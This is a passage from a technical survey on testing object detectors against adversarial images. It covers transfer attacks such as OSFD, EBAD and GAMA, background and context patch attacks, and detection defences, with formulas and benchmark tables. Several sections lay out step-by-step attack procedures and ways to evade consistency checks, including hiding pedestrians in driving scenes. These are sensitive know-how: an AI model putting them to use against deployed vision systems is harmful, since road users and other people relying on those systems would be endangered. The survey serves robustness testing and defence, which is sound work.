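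**Controls.** Testing with random noise of the same budget measures how much damage noise alone does. It lowered DETR's mAP only from 42.1 to 39.9, so an attack that lowers mAP slightly more than that has probably failed. An attack with no limit on pixel changes should bring mAP close to zero, because it could replace the photograph with a plain grey image. If it doesn't, the tester should fix the attack before drawing conclusions about the detector.

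## Testing with attacks made on another model

Most of the attacks in the previous section need the target detector's gradients. A transfer test instead uses adversarial images computed on a surrogate model and measures how much they degrade the target's performance.

### What a transfer test can show

A transfer test is the right choice when the real attacker cannot see inside the model, for example because a company offers it only as an online service. Such an attacker could also query the service repeatedly and adjust the image based on the outputs. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) reports that conventional query attacks need hundreds or thousands of queries. A service could notice or block that many, whereas a transferred image needs only one query.

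A tester who has the model's parameters should run a white-box attack as well. The transferred perturbation is only one of many within the perturbation budget, so

damage from a transferred perturbation ≤ damage from the worst perturbation

A large fall in mean average precision (mAP) therefore proves that the detector has a weakness, but a small fall may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match. If transferred images reduce mAP more than a white-box attack with the same budget does, the white-box attack missed a stronger perturbation within that budget.

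### Why attacks fail to transfer

An attack that follows one network's gradients exploits that network's peculiarities. Winter and colleagues ran TOG, which attacks a detector's training loss, on the YOLOv3 implementation that TOG's creators used. They then tested the resulting images on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a software library with many pretrained detectors. The table gives mAP.

| YOLOv3 implementation | Clean | Untargeted | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling, runner-up class | Mislabelling, least likely class |
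|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG's own | 78.72 | 1.88 | 37.09 | 17.22 | 20.53 | 16.44 |
| MMDetection | 75.84 | 59.47 | 68.15 | 66.87 | 70.24 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack cut the clean mAP by 98% on the implementation it was computed on and by 22% on the other. The two detectors share a design, so an attack of this kind needs more than the name of the target's architecture. The white-box results also depended on the setup. Chow and colleagues reported an mAP of 0.3 for their vanishing attack, compared with 17.22 here.

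Running an attack for more iterations can make it transfer worse. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes attacks on Faster R-CNN that transferred best after about 20 iterations and then began to overfit the surrogate. The previous section advised raising the number of iterations until mAP stops falling, but the surrogate's mAP is a poor guide in a transfer test. A tester can instead choose the number using a detector other than the surrogate and the target.

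Attacks also transfer better when they change the image more. Chow and colleagues made attacks on the same Faster R-CNN and found that UEA, which trains a network to produce perturbations, transferred better than TOG, RAP and DAG. They attribute this to UEA's larger distortion. A comparison of transfer attacks should therefore report how much each attack changes the image alongside how much it reduces the target model's accuracy.

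### OSFD: distorting the features that detectors share

Detectors differ most in the parts that produce boxes and classes, while many use the same or similar backbones. Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, therefore attack only the backbone's features. Their attack, OSFD, maximises

L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) · Σⱼ (Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x))²

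where x is the clean image, x′ the attacked one, Fᵢⱼ the j-th of the Nᵢ feature values at stage i of the backbone, and k a constant that they set to 3. T is a random transformation, drawn anew at each step. It rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the image, or enlarges it by up to 10%, and then blurs it.

The factor k and the transformation T together determine which features rise and which fall. Backbone features tend to be large on objects and close to zero elsewhere. Suppose a feature on the dog is 5 in both the clean and the attacked image. The difference in the formula is 5 − 3 × 5 = −10, so the attack can increase its square only by lowering the feature. Next to the dog, the clean feature is 0.2, but the attacked image has a value of 2 because the rotation has moved part of the dog there. The difference is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the attack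 raises the feature. As the features on the dog weaken and those around it become more like an object's, the detector loses the original box and often reports false ones nearby.

Without the rotation, the feature next to the dog would also be 0.2 in the attacked image. The difference would be −0.4, and the attack would lower the feature there too. This matches an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which removing all the transformations raised the average mAP of the unseen detectors under attack from 3.9 to 19.5. Removing only the rotation raised it to 6.2, and removing only the resizing or only the blur raised it to less than 5.

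The test used 2,000 images from VOC 2012, resized to fit 800 by 800 pixels, with an L-infinity budget of 5/255 and 200 attack steps. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Each of the last four columns gives results for adversarial images made on one surrogate model.

| Target and backbone | Clean | YOLOv3 | VFNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
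| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VFNet, ResNet-50 | 66.2 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 12.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin | 65.6 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| YOLOF, ResNet-50 | 59.1 | 9.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| YOLOX, CSPDarknet | 71.7 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

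A shared backbone predicts transfer better than a shared detector type. VFNet is a convolutional detector and DETR a transformer detector, but both use ResNet-50, and attack images made on VFNet reduced DETR's mAP to 0.1. The same images reduced mAP only to 11.9 on YOLOX, which has a different backbone. TOG, a weaker attack, shows the same pattern, with its VFNet images reducing mAP to 4.6 on DETR and 40.5 on YOLOX. Five of the eight detectors have ResNet backbones, so averages over this set favour attacks made on a ResNet.

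### EBAD: weighting several surrogates

An attacker who does not know the target's backbone can attack several surrogates at once, hoping that an image that fools all of them also fools the target. The simplest way to combine the surrogates is to sum their losses, but detectors compute their losses differently. Cai and colleagues found that YOLOv3's loss for a targeted attack was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so projected gradient descent (PGD) on the sum mostly attacks YOLOv3.

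Their attack, EBAD, gives each of the N surrogates the weight

αᵢ = (Σⱼ Lⱼ) / (N · Lᵢ)

With losses of 60 for YOLOv3 and 1 for Faster R-CNN, the weights are 61/120 ≈ 0.51 and 61/2 = 30.5. Each weighted loss is then 30.5, so both surrogates start with equal influence.

These weights use no information about the target. EBAD then adjusts them as follows.

1. Compute an adversarial example on the surrogates with the balanced weights.
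2. Send it to the target and stop if the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise raise or lower one surrogate's weight by a fixed step, recompute the adversarial example, and query the target again.
4. Keep the weight that gave the target the lowest loss against the attacker's goal, and move on to the next surrogate.

Cai and colleagues used 500 photographs from VOC 2007 with two to six objects each. In each photograph, the attack had to change the detected class of one randomly chosen object to a class that was not in the original detections. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the attacker could make up to five queries. The table gives the success rate in percent, with an L-infinity budget of 10/255 except in the last row.

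| Weights | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | RetinaNet | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.9 | 91.5 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Balanced | 71.1 | 85.7 | 30.9 | 12.2 |
| Adjusted, not balanced | 61.4 | 99.4 | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| Balanced and adjusted | 86.0 | 96.9 | 53.2 | 29.0 |
| Balanced and adjusted, budget 30/255 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 78.9 | 58.8 |

Balancing more than doubled the success rate on both targets without any queries. Adjusting the weights raised it further, partly because this gives the attack several attempts, and it succeeds if any of its images does. Most of the improvement came in the first two queries.

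DETR was the hardest of the five targets to attack in every setting. With the 10/255 budget, the success rate on DETR rose from 10.6% with one surrogate to 29.0% with two and 53.2% with five. The move from one surrogate to two also added the weight adjustment, which has no effect with a single surrogate.

To transfer well to another task, an attack needs surrogate models trained for that task. Images made on detectors did little damage to semantic segmentation models, which give every pixel a class, and images made on segmentation models did little damage to detectors. When Cai and colleagues attacked two detectors and two segmentation models together, a single image with a perturbation budget of 10/255 succeeded 60 to 70% of the time on an unseen model of each kind.

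EBAD needs the target's loss to adjust its weights, so it is not a pure transfer attack, and Winter and colleagues class it as grey-box for this reason. A service that returns only boxes does not report the loss, but an attacker can still use the balanced weights and try several sets of them. CAA, an older attack on the same two surrogates, fixes the ratio of their weights at four to one. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) combines CAA with changes to the other objects in the scene.

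### Generators trained on photographs with several objects

OSFD and EBAD compute a new perturbation for each image. Winter and colleagues needed 44 seconds per image with OSFD and 17 with EBAD. At that speed, OSFD would take about 60 hours on the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007. A generator is a network that learns to turn any photograph into an adversarial example in one pass. Most earlier generators were trained on ImageNet photographs with one main object.

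*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) trained a generator on VOC or COCO against a multi-label classifier, using CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on about 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers.

1. Write a caption for each pair of classes that appear together in at least one training photograph, such as "a photo depicts car and bicycle". Turn each caption into a list of 512 numbers with CLIP's text network.
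2. Pass a training photograph through the generator and limit the change to 10/255 per pixel value.
3. Run the clean and altered photographs through the surrogate classifier and take the features z and z′ from a middle layer.
4. Draw some captions at random and keep the one that CLIP finds least similar to the photograph.
5. Update the generator to lower the loss, and repeat with the next photographs.

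The loss has three parts:

cos(z, z′) − (1/K) · ‖c − z′‖² + (1/K) · (‖z′ − t‖² + max(0, m − ‖z′ − z‖))

Here c is CLIP's list for the clean photograph, t is its list for the chosen mismatched caption, K is the number of values in each list, and m is a margin of 1. Lowering the loss moves the altered photograph's features away from those that the surrogate and CLIP compute for the clean photograph, and towards those that CLIP computes for the caption.

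It is not obvious why the caption should help. The surrogate and CLIP were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect the tenth number in the surrogate's feature vector to mean the same as the tenth in CLIP's caption embedding. The attack became stronger with each CLIP term that Aich and colleagues added, but the gain might come from pushing features towards any distant point. Replacing the caption embeddings with random vectors would test this.

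The table shows the results for generators trained on VOC and used to attack models trained on COCO. BIA is an earlier generator that uses only the surrogate's features. The classifier column gives the Hamming score, which measures agreement between the predicted and correct labels, averaged over six multi-label classifiers. The other columns give mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The Hamming score evidently does not count every correct "absent" decision, because the classifiers' score on clean images would then be close to 100.

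| Attack and surrogate | Six classifiers | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 58.2 | 55.4 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| BIA, VGG-19 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 31.8 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| GAMA, VGG-19 | 16.4 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| BIA, ResNet-152 | 35.6 | 32.1 | 27.5 | 20.5 | 25.6 |
| GAMA, ResNet-152 | 27.9 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

Although the generators were trained without any detector, GAMA with ResNet-152 reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 70% and that of DETR by 87%. Every attack in the table degraded the two transformer detectors more than the two convolutional ones.

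The averages combine very different scores for individual classifiers. Under GAMA with VGG-19 as surrogate, a VGG-19 trained on COCO scored 3.8 and a ResNet-152 scored 28.3, so a similar network helped the attacker here too. GAMA also did not beat earlier generators in every setup. When the generators were trained on COCO with VGG-19 as surrogate, the four detectors' average mAP was 11.3 under the older TAP and 18.7 under GAMA.

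Using several surrogates helped EBAD but not GAMA. A GAMA generator trained against three classifiers at once lowered the average Hamming score on VOC only to 43.6, while the best of the three generators trained against one classifier lowered it to 32.7. Unequal loss sizes probably do not explain this, because Aich and colleagues scale all features to the same length before computing the loss. They suggest that the middle layers of the three networks add little to one another.

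The attack was weaker on tasks less similar to the one its generator was trained on. A generator trained on VOC with VGG-19 cut the average accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers from 73.8% to 19.6%, but accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 56.6% on classifiers for small images and for types of birds, cars and aircraft.

*Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the differences between parts of a photograph instead of captions. Its LPD-Attack compares small regions of the surrogate's feature maps. For a region on the person's head in the altered street photograph, the loss pushes the features away from those of the head in the clean photograph and towards those of other places, such as the car door or the dog. Another term compares the two feature maps as a whole. The method doesn't need outlines of the objects,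 since any two places in a cluttered scene are likely to show different things. It is probably less effective on a photograph that is mostly sky, where the regions resemble one another.

The tests cover four levels of difficulty, which are also a useful plan for other transfer tests:

- The target is the surrogate itself.
- The target is a different classifier trained on the same dataset.
- Both the classifier and the dataset differ, as when a generator trained on VOC attacks a COCO classifier.
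- The task differs as well, as when the same generator attacks a single-label ImageNet classifier.

Aich and colleagues report that LPD-Attack transferred better overall than three earlier generators.

### How robust transformer detectors are

Winter and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each attack removed. Each attack column names the detector used to compute the adversarial images or, for EBAD, the detector queried. Italics mark white-box results, which were measured on a surrogate.

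| Target and backbone | Clean mAP | EBAD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 75.8 | *74.5* | *91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | *72.5* | 90.7 | *95.7* | 89.8 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | *99.4* |
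| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Only DINO kept most of its accuracy, so the results do not support a general claim that transformers resist attacks made on another model. DETR is also a transformer detector, but every version of OSFD removed about 90% of its mAP. Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, Swin-T, lost 85.5% of its mAP on adversarial images made on YOLOv3, a convolutional detector.

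DINO has a much larger backbone than the other detectors and the highest clean mAP, and unlike DETR it combines a transformer detector with a transformer backbone. The test cannot show which of these differences protected it. The surrogate's backbone clearly mattered, because OSFD images made on a ResNet-50 detector removed 15.4% of DINO's mAP, while those made on Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, a smaller version of DINO's backbone, removed 40.2%. The Swin-T images also removed at least 67% of the mAP of every other target, so a tester who can use only one surrogate should consider a detector with a Swin backbone.

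Winter and colleagues attribute part of DINO's robustness to the fact that it was never a surrogate in the benchmark. EBAD's low numbers have a similar cause. To keep the test black-box, the researchers let EBAD query only its own surrogates, so the table does not show how well it would do with a few queries to DINO.

Transferred images did much less damage than white-box attacks, so they understate the worst case. In the previous section, the strongest attack on attention and the vanishing attack by Yahn and colleagues each removed over 95% of the mAP of a DINO with Swin-L, while the transferred images removed no more than about 40%. The white-box budget of 8/255 was close to the largest change OSFD made in the benchmark, 7/255, so a larger budget does not explain the difference. The two tests also used different photographs and definitions of mAP, but this is unlikely to explain so large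 a gap.

Neither test settles how DINO would fare against an attacker who uploads ordinary files. The white-box attacks may lose much of their effect when the software resizes the image, as AFOG did on DETR. The transferred images were made on surrogates much smaller than DINO. A more informative test would run OSFD on another detector with a Swin-L backbone, save the attacked images at their original size, and run DINO on them.

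### Detectors that find objects named in text

An open-vocabulary detector finds whatever objects the user names in text, so its classes can change with every request. The detectors in the transfer tests above all have a fixed list of COCO classes, so their results may not carry over to open-vocabulary detectors. The closest evidence comes from Aich and colleagues, who altered some VOC photographs with GAMA and found that this changed which two VOC classes CLIP matched to them best. This evidence is weak because they show only a few examples and GAMA's generator was trained with CLIP's own embeddings.

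OSFD may suit attacks on detectors whose backbone is a published image network, since its loss uses only the backbone's features. An attacker can run OSFD on that network without access to the rest of the detector.

The result may depend on which name is used for an object, as it may with vision-language classifiers, so a tester should compute the attack with one name, such as "car", and score it with others, such as "automobile". The tester should also search for objects that are not in the photograph, because an attack may add false boxes for any name a user might type.

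## How backgrounds and nearby objects affect attacks and defences

A detector's score for an object depends partly on the pixels around it. An attacker can change those pixels to make the detector miss or mislabel the object, and a defender can use them to check whether a detected object fits its scene. How well the attack or the defence works depends on what surrounds the object.

### Busy texture and many objects

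An image can be cluttered because its background has a busy texture, such as leaves or gravel, or because it contains many objects. Either can occur without much of the other, as in a photo of a bird in a hedge or of a laid table in front of a white wall.

Busy texture mainly affects defences that search an image for an adversarial patch, because the texture can resemble a patch. Having many objects has more effects, because one change can disturb several of them and, as the first section described, one object can raise the score for another.

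Working well on ordinary backgrounds does not protect a detector from attacks that change the background. Suppose the raw score for "dog" is 2.0 from the dog's own pixels plus a contribution from the surroundings, and the detector reports the dog if the total is above 0. In ordinary photographs the surroundings contribute between −0.5 and 0.5, so the detector always finds the dog. An attacker who can set background pixels freely is not limited to that range, and a pattern that contributes −2.5 lowers the total to −0.5, so the detector misses the dog.

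### A patch that touches no object

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) hid objects from YOLOv2, a one-stage detector, using a patch that did not overlap them. They ran the attack on VOC 2007 with a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top-left corner of a 416 by 416 input, covering just under 6% of the image. For each class, they kept only the images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch.

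1. Start with a black patch.
2. Find the candidate boxes that match the true objects of the chosen class.
3. Change the patch to lower the probability of that class in those boxes.
4. Clip the patch to valid pixel values.
5. Repeat until the detector reports no object of the class, or for at most 250 iterations.

A patch can also lower average precision without hiding any objects, because the detector may draw many false boxes on it. Saha and colleagues therefore ignored false boxes on the patch when they computed the score.

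The attack reduced mean average precision (mAP) from 76.0 to 55.4. White, random-noise and out-of-context patches left it between 75.9 and 76.3, so the damage came from the optimised pattern. The drop in precision varied widely between classes. Average precision fell from 83.3 to 48.0 for trains but only from 76.3 to 71.3 for dining tables, so a test on one class is a poor guide to the others.

A single patch per class, computed on half of the images, reduced mAP from 76.9 to 56.2 on the other half. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, patches of this kind cut average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians. All these scores include boxes with a confidence as low as 0.005, so an application that ignores boxes below 0.5 might lose more objects than one would expect from the scores.

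### Training a detector to rely less on context

Saha and colleagues also trained YOLOv2 to draw less on pixels outside each object. Their method, Grad-Defense, measures how strongly each position (i, j) of a middle layer influences the score y of a detection:

βᵢⱼ = Σₖ |∂y / ∂Aᵢⱼᵏ|

where Aᵢⱼᵏ is the value of feature k at that position. It divides these numbers by their sum over the whole layer and adds a term to the training loss:

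L = −(share of the total influence that comes from inside the object's box)

If 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, the term is −0.7, and training pushes it towards −1.

They compared this with two other ways of limiting context. One pastes objects from other photographs into the training images, so the surroundings become a less reliable cue. The other replaces the filters in the later layers with 1 by 1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions. The table gives mAP when the attacker computes a new set of patches for each version of the detector.

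| YOLOv2 version | Clean | Corner patch | Share of clean mAP kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 | 73% |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 85% |
| Pasted objects in training | 65.67 | 60.35 | 92% |
| 1 by 1 filters | 59.55 | 59.57 | 100% |

The patch had no effect on the version with 1 by 1 filters, probably because its influence could no longer reach the objects from the corner. But this version scored 17 points lower on clean images, with the largest drops for large objects. Average precision fell from 77.0 to 43.0 for sofas but only from 79.5 to 74.0 for cars. Covering a large object takes a wide window, so a fixed limit on the window cuts off parts of the object as well as context.

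Grad-Defense scored highest of all the defences on both clean and attacked images, but two gaps in the test remain. The defence limits influence at a middle layer, where features inside the box already draw on some pixels outside it, so a patch close to the object may do more damage than one in the corner. The training may also weaken the gradients an attacker follows without removing the underlying vulnerability. A tester could check this by computing patches on the standard YOLOv2 and applying them to the defended version.

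### Faint changes to the background

A background attack does not need a visible patch. Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, made small changes inside a few background regions to attack the network that proposes regions in two-stage detectors and the whole network in one-stage detectors.

The patch attack's loss has three parts. The first raises the score of the strongest wrong class for each correctly detected object. The second pushes the object's box away from its true position. The third raises the score of an object class in boxes that overlap the patches but contain no object, so that false detections rank above real ones.

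The attack also chooses where to put the patches:

1. Group objects that lie close together.
2. Around each group, consider patches with about a fifth of the object's size, at a distance of at least a fifth of the longest side of the largest box.
3. Keep the three patches in which the loss has the strongest gradient, provided that they do not overlap.
4. Change the pixels inside the patches, and enlarge the patches in small steps.

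The grouping exploits clutter in the form of many objects. The closer two objects are, the more their windows overlap, so one patch between the person and the dog in the street photograph could disturb both. Li and colleagues report severe damage to five two-stage and eight one-stage detectors on COCO. They had full access to every detector they attacked, so their results do not show that such faint patches transfer to detectors the attacker cannot access.

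Some attacks on background patches limit the change with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the mean squared change falls. A root-mean-square change of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale gives a PSNR of about 30 decibels. If the PSNR is calculated over the whole image but the patches cover only 2% of it, the same PSNR allows a root-mean-square change of about 57 inside the patches. The PSNR of a background patch should therefore be calculated only over the pixels in the patch.

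### Changing the neighbours to support a false label

The attack CAA, which an earlier section compared with EBAD, changes the labels of other objects to make a false label more plausible. Cai and colleagues built it on three sets of statistics from the training photographs:

- how often an object of one class appears with an object of another,
- how far apart the two usually are, as a share of the image diagonal,
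- how large the second object usually is.

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to report a bird as a table. Chairs account for 46% of the objects that appear with tables in these statistics, so "chair" is a likely label for a second bird in the photograph.

1. Compute a perturbation on two surrogate detectors that changes only the victim, and send the image to the target detector.
2. If the attack fails, draw a label from the classes that often appear with the false label.
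3. Give this label to another object in the photograph, called a helper. If there are no objects left, add a false one at the usual distance and size.
4. Compute a new perturbation for all the labels together, and query the target again.
5. Stop after a success or after five helpers.

Cai and colleagues compared this attack with one that changes only the victim and one that chooses the helpers' labels and locations at random. They used 500 photographs from each dataset, and each photograph contained two to six objects. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged for this report over the six detectors that were not surrogates.

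| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Victim only | Random helpers | Context-based helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 10/255 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| VOC, 20/255 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| VOC, 30/255 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| COCO, 10/255 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| COCO, 20/255 | 18.6 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| COCO, 30/255 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 34.9 |

Context-based helpers did best on average in every setting, but random helpers produced between half and four fifths of the gain, so plausible neighbours explain only part of the improvement. Changing the other objects may help, whatever they are changed to, because it removes evidence for the victim's true label. Attacks with helpers also get up to six attempts, while the attack on the victim alone appears to get one. The extra attempts also make it harder to interpret the finding that success rises with the number of helpers and levels off at four or five. A fairer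 comparison would give the victim-only attack six attempts from different random starting points.

The success rule is the same as for EBAD, so an attack counts as a success even if the detector also reports the true label. An attacker does not need the target's training data to estimate the co-occurrence statistics, since the tables for VOC and COCO had an average correlation of 0.90 over their 20 shared classes.

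### Comparing each region with its context

A defender can use the same regularities to detect attacks. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a check called SCEME on top of Faster R-CNN.

1. Take the features of every proposed region, and add one set of features for the whole scene.
2. Let a small network update each region's features with information from the other regions and the scene. The network computes gates, which are numbers that control how much of this information to use.
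3. Combine the region's original features with the gate values into a context profile.
4. Pass the profile to an autoencoder for the class that the detector reported. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and it does this badly for inputs unlike those in its training.
5. Flag the region if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

If an attack causes a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, the autoencoder for speed limit signs receives the profile of a sign at a road junction and reconstructs it poorly.

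On VOC and COCO, SCEME detected attacks that mislabelled, hid or added an object with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 0.87 and 0.99. AUC is the probability that an attacked region gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The COCO test covered only the 11 classes with the most training data.

The AUC does not measure how many attacks the check would detect at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues reported these detection rates for 1,000 altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN had misclassified. "Appearance only" is a version of SCEME without the gate values.

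| False alarms among clean regions | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by SCEME | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| Detected by appearance only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |

Explicit context helped most at the strictest setting. However, the false-alarm rate is per region, and an image has hundreds of regions. If a detector proposes 300 regions and errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per region produces at least one false alarm in 26% of clean images, and a rate of 1% in 95%. Overlapping regions tend to share errors, so the real figures would be lower, but a tester should still measure false alarms per image.

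In most cases, the check's AUC first fell or stayed level as the number of objects rose, and then improved. Li and colleagues suggest that, at first, the added objects make each object smaller without providing much extra information about the others. An attack on one object can also cause a false alarm on its neighbour. In one example, the check flagged a person because the horse next to them was misclassified.

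Li and colleagues assumed that no attack targets the region proposal stage, but RAP, described earlier, does. The attacker in their tests knew Faster R-CNN but did not try to evade SCEME.

### Checking the list of detected objects

SCEME needs the internal features of Faster R-CNN. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, check only the detector's output, so their method also works with YOLO. They divide the image into a 3-by-3 grid and turn each object into a word that combines its class and cell, such as "dog, cell 8", so that the objects in an image form a sentence.

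SCENE-BERT, a language model, learns from sentences made from the true labels. To check a photograph, it takes a sentence describing the reported objects, hides one word at a time and predicts the hidden word from the rest. The photograph's score is the lowest probability the model gives to any reported object, and a score below a threshold raises an alarm.

Yin and colleagues tested the check on photographs with at least two objects, against whole-image attacks with an L-infinity budget of 10/255. The table gives AUC for Faster R-CNN. Feature squeezing is a check that doesn't use context. It compares the detector's output on the original image with its output on a smoothed copy with fewer colours.

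| Dataset | Check | Wrong label | Hidden object | Added object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VOC | Feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| COCO | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO | Feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

On COCO, SCENE-BERT was barely better than chance at detecting that an attack had hidden an object. COCO photographs contain more objects, and the list of detected objects usually remains plausible when one is missing. For example, if an attack hides one of the two people in the street photograph, the list still contains a person, a car and a dog.

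The paper gives no detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, but they can be roughly estimated from the AUC. If the scores of clean and attacked images both followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 would mean detecting 50% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an AUC of 0.88 would mean detecting 25%, and an AUC of 0.55 less than 2%. The real scores are not normally distributed, since many attacked images score close to zero, so these estimates only indicate the scale.

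SCENE-BERT can also flag genuine scenes that are unusual, such as a clean photograph of a cow and a boat shown by Yin and colleagues. Since the score depends on the least likely object, false alarms should become more common as the number of objects grows. If each genuine object independently has a 2% chance of looking implausible, a photograph with two objects raises a false alarm about 4% of the time, and one with eight objects about 15% of the time.

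### Comparing two models on the same image

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare the output of an object detector with that of an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object. An object counts as consistent if both models give it the same label and their boxes overlap with an IoU above a limit such as 0.5. The score of an image is

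C = 2 · (consistent objects) / (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation model)

and a score below a threshold raises an alarm. Unlike SCEME and SCENE-BERT, this check does not ask whether an object fits its scene.

The researchers attacked 11 models on 1,000 driving photographs, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and a budget of 16/255. When the attack targeted only one model of a pair, all 30 pairs reached an AUC above 0.85, and most exceeded 0.95. The best pairs, which combined models with similar designs, reached 0.999. In these pairs, attacks on one model also damaged the other, but the two made different mistakes.

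For Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, one of the best pairs, Chen and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.9% but no corresponding false-alarm rate. They note that a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms and one of 0.2 would miss attacks.

The attacks in this test disrupted the whole output, which makes them easy to notice. An attack on a single object in a crowded scene would be much harder to detect. Suppose both models find the same 20 objects, and an attack hides one pedestrian from the detector alone. The score falls only slightly, from 1 to 0.97 (2 × 19 / 39), which is still higher than the 0.91 that one pair averaged on clean images. A tester should include attacks on single objects and report the results by the number of objects in the scene.

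### Attacks that take the check into account

An attacker who knows about a consistency check can try to satisfy it. Chen and colleagues tested this by attacking both models at once and adding a term that rewards similar outputs. The table gives mAP for both models and the average consistency score.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
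| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both models, rewarding similar outputs | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack raised consistency from 0.10 to 0.52 and still removed almost all of both models' accuracy. When the researchers gave the similarity term its largest weight, the AUC was still 0.95, which they regard as evidence that the defence works. By the rough conversion above, a defence with that AUC could miss half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

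Stronger attacks on this check may also be possible. The similarity term compares the models' candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression (NMS), not the final lists that determine C. An attacker could instead try to make both models output the same false list, such as the true list without one pedestrian.

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) describes an attack designed to evade a check on which objects appear together. The attacker finds the objects in the photograph and uses a co-occurrence table to choose new labels that form a plausible combination. The attack counts as successful only if the detector gives the victim object its false label and the check finds no inconsistency. Testers should use the same definition whenever a detector's output is checked in this way.

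Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot detect attacks that produce a plausible scene. In their examples, it missed a person relabelled as a horse next to another person, and a keyboard relabelled as a laptop next to another laptop. They argue that such attacks probably do less harm, since mistaking a bus for a car is unlikely to cause a collision. That argument does not apply to hidden objects, because hiding one pedestrian from a group leaves a plausible scene and could be very dangerous.

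The label hierarchy described in an earlier section failed in the same way. It detected most attacks that ignored its rules but none of the GMLA-β attacks, which followed them.

### Searching for the patch itself

Some defences look for an adversarial patch and remove it before detection. Jedi searches for regions with high entropy, and PAD for regions that differ from their surroundings.

Entropy measures how varied the pixel values in a region are:

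H = −Σᵥ pᵥ · log₂ pᵥ

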